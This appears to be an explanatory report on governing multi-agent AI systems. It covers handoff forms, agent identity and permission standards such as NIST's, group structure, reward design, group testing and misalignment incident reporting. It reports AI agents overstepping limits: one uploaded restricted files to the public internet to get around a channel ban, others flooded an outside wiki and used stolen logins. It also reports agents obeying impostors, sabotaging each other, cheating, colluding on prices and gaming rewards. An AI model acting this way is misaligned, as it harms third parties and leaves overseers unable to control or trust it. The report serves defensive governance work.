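| When to stop | If the work requires a change to the billing tables, ask the developer | Harness, from the developer's request |

The new agent discovers that the last files fail because a column in the billing tables has the wrong type. If it had received only the note "nearly finished, one type error left", the obvious fix would be to change the column. But the form in its context includes a rule against changing the column and lists somebody to ask. The agent can also check the customer numbers before relying on them.

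Copying becomes more important as handoffs accumulate. If each free summary has an independent 80% chance of keeping the rule about the billing tables, the chance that the rule survives five handoffs is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

The real chance may be higher, because rules that survive one summary tend to survive the next. But a rule that the harness copies should never disappear.

Chen's experiments support copying the limits, because violations of company rules did not rise when the harness excluded those rules from compaction. The other fields have less support. Anthropic's research system uses some similar fields for its subagents, but Anthropic reported no controlled test of them. A useful experiment would give agents the same unfinished work with either a free-form summary or a complete form that includes sources and doubts.

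Forms use up tokens and may lack a field for something their designer did not foresee. Agents can also fill them in badly, for example by writing "none" under open doubts because that is easiest. The fields that agents write could still contain instructions like those in OpenAI's 27 summaries, so the harness should mark only the copied fields as instructions. A link to the full trajectory would let the new agent look up anything the form leaves out.

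### Identity, delegation and reputation

Knowing where a claim came from helps only if the receiving agent can verify the sender. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash obeyed an impostor who had copied its owner's display name. The agents that built OpenAI's first message board in May 2026 shared a login, so it could not show which of them had posted what. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues proposed shared systems outside the agents as a general remedy. These systems would link actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and repair harm.

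The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already carry messages between agents and tools, and companies can combine them with older standards for identity and permissions. Fisher (2026) argues for this approach in *Back to the Future*, written on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of Fisher's post, lists several of these older standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a program act for a user with a limited token instead of a password. SPIFFE gives a running program its own verifiable identity. Transaction Tokens carry authorisation details along a chain of calls, so a database at the end can check on whose behalf a subagent is acting.

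With these standards, a company can make permissions narrower at each step. If $P$ is a set of permissions, the rule is

$$P_{\text{subagent}} \subseteq P_{\text{orchestrator}} \subseteq P_{\text{user}}$$

A developer who can read and change the billing tables might give the orchestrator a token that only allows it to read them. The orchestrator could then let a subagent read the tables for an hour, but not change them. If a subagent falsely reports that the user has agreed to drop the database, the orchestrator may accept the report, but its token still does not allow it to drop anything.

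NIST is working out how to apply such standards to agents. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In the same month, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), invited comments on how to identify agents, authorise them and keep records that nobody can later deny. In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out ten principles. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary access that its operator can withdraw. Its actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter.

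NIST acknowledges that today's technology does not fully meet all ten principles. The complete system is still a proposal, and NIST plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but the system's parts have protected ordinary software for years. A company would have to issue and withdraw credentials for large numbers of agents, some of which exist for only minutes. Tracing agents' actions to people also creates a privacy risk. @IT reports that nobody has settled how a website should distinguish a consumer from that consumer's agent.

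A valid identity does not guarantee that an agent will act honestly either. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in a web page still has a valid identity, and only its permissions limit the damage it can do.

Reputation for agents is still only a proposal. It might discourage dishonesty, but Anthropic says agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose". Suppose an agent earns 10 from an honest deal and 50 from cheating. If it cheats and loses the next 20 deals as a result, it makes 40 more than it would have honestly, but forgoes 200. If it can return under a new name for free, it gains the extra 40 every time. Anthropic points out that people can copy or repurpose an agent at will, so its reputation should probably belong to its owner. Otherwise, a new identity would have to cost more than 40. Owners could also have their agents praise one another, which would be easy on a site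 like Moltbook, where one person can run many accounts.

### How to organise a group

Operators can also change who talks to whom and who decides. Several such measures have had some testing, with mixed results:

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Result so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate claim file for each task | Agents duplicating work | Worked fairly well for Carlini's 16 agents | Agents with different tasks can still all get stuck on the same bug |
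| A forum or group chat | Missing facts and conflicting plans | Helped GPT-5.4 agents schedule meetings, but showed no clear gain per token in finding security flaws | Errors can reach everyone at once |
| Assigned teams or a chief executive | Lack of direction | Made little difference to Anthropic's game-builders | The group depends on its leader's judgement |
| Different models in one group | Shared mistakes | Lowered success at web browsing under an orchestrator and raised it slightly among peers | Weaker members can hold back stronger ones |
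| Limits on contact | Spread of bad behaviour | A planted belief seldom reached the group when its first carrier could write to only one agent | Useful facts also spread less |

Restricting which agents can write to each other can greatly reduce the number of links. If 20 agents can all write to one another, there are $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ links. If 19 of them can write only to the twentieth, an orchestrator, there are 19 links. An operator can inspect these more easily, but any fact the orchestrator fails to pass on is lost to the other agents, and its mistakes can affect all of them.

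Forbidding contact in the prompt may not be enough. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that had to complete a workbook together in April 2026 using only local files. The agents needed to share files but had no easy permitted way to do it, so one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link. An operator should therefore block forbidden channels technically and also provide a permitted one that works. OpenAI's training runs also suggest that a permitted channel helps, since agents there sometimes improvised their own when the official tool was switched off.

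Shared rules have a similar weakness if they exist only as text, like the HOLDs on the July 2026 message board. Software could lock a file so that no other agent can overwrite it, but a lock would also have stopped the team on that board that restored a missing file while its owner was away. Operators could have software enforce the rules that should have no exceptions and let agents negotiate the others on a forum.

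### Stopping when a task is impossible

Agents given impossible tasks, like many on that board, should tell a person that the task is impossible, but they need a way to do so. An operator could give them a tool for marking a task as blocked, in which they state the reason, the evidence and the name of the person who will decide what happens next.

Agents also need a reason to use it. If training rewards only solved tasks, an honest report that a task is impossible earns nothing. A developer could include some tasks known to be impossible and give full credit for reporting those, but no credit for giving up on solvable ones. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its task is impossible, and a cheat would go unnoticed half the time. The expected rewards are

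| Choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Report that the task is impossible | 0.9 |
| Keep trying honestly | At most 0.1 |
| Cheat | 0.5 |

Reporting is the best option here, though an agent that is fairly sure it can solve a task still does better to continue. But if the cheat went unnoticed more than 90% of the time, cheating would be the best option, so developers would still have to find and close such loopholes. These numbers are only an illustration, and researchers would need to test the method in groups of agents. Agents would also have to ask for a human early enough. In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, they often asked only after sabotaging each other.

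Requests for help also take up people's attention. According to @IT, NIST warns that users who see too many approval requests may start approving them by reflex, as people do with repeated login prompts. One alternative is a "flight plan", in which people approve a range of actions in advance and the system stops an agent that goes outside that range. For the move to Rust, the plan might allow code edits and test runs but not database changes.

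If people had to approve only irreversible actions, an agent would request approval about 8 times per 1,000 actions, based on the average rate in Anthropic's usage data. This assumes that the harness can recognise irreversible actions.

### Conflicting aims in training

Developers want agents to resist manipulation but accept correction, and to cooperate but not collude. These aims conflict because the desired and undesired behaviour can look the same. The instruction "Stop work and delete those files" may be a correction from the agent's owner or an attack by a stranger with no authority over it. An agreement between agents may be cooperation or collusion, depending on whose interests it serves.

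Training for one aim can therefore undermine the other. Anderson expects different side effects from different kinds of training. Agents trained as subagents may too readily abandon their own task for one assigned by a group. Tight limits on tokens and turns may also lead them to write messages that people can't read. If developers reward each agent for its contribution to a joint task, agents may claim credit for others' work or disguise their own so that nobody can copy it. Competitive training may teach agents to exploit one another and to hold their goals more firmly, which makes them harder to correct.

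The evidence for these effects is uneven. The July case gives some support to the worry about subagents. In Vending-Bench Arena, the model that Anthropic trained without practice against hostile agents was more honest but easier to cheat. The concern about credit is a prediction. Anderson also doubts that adding another model to grade the agents' behaviour would solve the problem, because as long as misbehaviour earned a high reward, agents would have a reason to misbehave more subtly. Some training involves less conflict. For example, OpenAI's training for remembering instructions should help with most tasks.

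Verified identities could make it easier for agents to resist manipulation while still accepting correction. Developers could train agents to accept corrections that the harness confirms are from the owner, and to treat other messages only as information. The agent would then depend less on judging how convincing a message sounds. The method fails if somebody steals the owner's login, and the agent may reject a genuine correction that arrives through another agent.

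Collusion is harder to address because checking an agent's login does not show whose interests its agreements serve. Developers can tell agents to act independently and remove their private channels, but the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment matched prices using only a public list. Preventing that might require changing the market, for example by temporarily hiding rivals' prices, which would also make it harder for customers to compare prices.

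### Testing whole groups

Agents that each pass their own tests may behave differently as a group. Anderson recalls that the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Anthropic disclosed the case in November 2025. Testing whether one agent refuses an openly harmful request would not have revealed this weakness.

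Developers publish few tests of groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds in the system cards that accompany new models: Vending-Bench Arena, and some basic tests of group capabilities in the Claude Opus 5 card.

Cost is probably one reason. A developer that tested five group sizes, three run lengths and four mixtures of models, 20 times each, would need

$$5 \times 3 \times 4 \times 20 = 1{,}200 \text{ runs}$$

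With an average of 30 agents per group, these runs would require 36,000 agents. Twenty runs of a combination would still have only an 18% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in 1% of its runs. Developers will have to choose the combinations closest to real use and may miss failures that appear only in the others.

### Agents with different owners

A company cannot test its agents with every agent they might meet, and its rules do not bind agents that belong to others. Reid and colleagues build their Australian framework around this objection. They distinguish three situations by how much common governance the agents have:

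| Situation | Who can act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | That organisation | The agents may still interact badly |
| Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules | The members together, each with control over only its own agents | Their interests may conflict |
| Agents meet on the open internet | No central authority | Failures can spread through a whole population of agents |

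One reply to the objection is that a company can still protect itself by giving its agents a narrow purpose and few permissions, and by having them ignore unverified senders. Reid and colleagues treat restricted scope as one of two approaches to the open internet. This approach makes agents less useful and protects a company from strangers more than it protects strangers from the company's agents.

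A shared platform, such as a marketplace, could require every agent to have an identified owner who pays a deposit, and it could exclude owners whose agents cheat. But its rules apply only on the platform.

On the open internet, common standards could make agents traceable across companies, but NIST's standards are voluntary, and people who want to cause harm have little reason to adopt them. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but this might shut out legitimate ones. The objection is therefore strongest for the open internet, where no company can solve the problem alone. The Australian report's second approach is for many parties to share governance there. Reid and colleagues also describe risks that no existing organisation can handle, but do not recommend a policy for them.

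### Investigating and reporting incidents

A good account of an incident can help other companies avoid similar ones. OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the July case, but outsiders have also uncovered an incident that it had not disclosed. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used the wiki's edit history to reconstruct deleted pages. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites. Outsiders can investigate this way without the developer's permission, but only if agents leave public traces, and a wiki's edit history does not include the agents' reasoning.

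Existing reporting rules did not clearly cover the case. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki are not obviously either.

OpenAI published its own voluntary rules on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six cases. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within 6 business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. This would be a clear improvement, since OpenAI had known about at least two of the six cases since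 25 May.

However, complex cases have no fixed timetable, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The deadlines therefore do not cover the kind of incident outsiders most urgently need to know about. OpenAI's staff also decide what to publish, and the company warns that its six reports do not indicate how often the behaviour they describe occurs. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

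In October, NIST and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they include notifying the government and confirming that a problem is contained before agents resume work. Confirming containment fits the July case well, since new agents were leaving messages again two days after OpenAI had replaced the package store.

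In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a security company executive, objects that the practices leave the victims of such incidents exposed. The July timeline supports this, since Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, six days before an alert led OpenAI to the cause. Better procedures at OpenAI might have shortened that delay, but a victim cannot rely on a developer that does not yet know its agents are responsible. Traceable identities might help a victim contact the right company, but not if the agents use stolen logins, as they did at Hugging Face.
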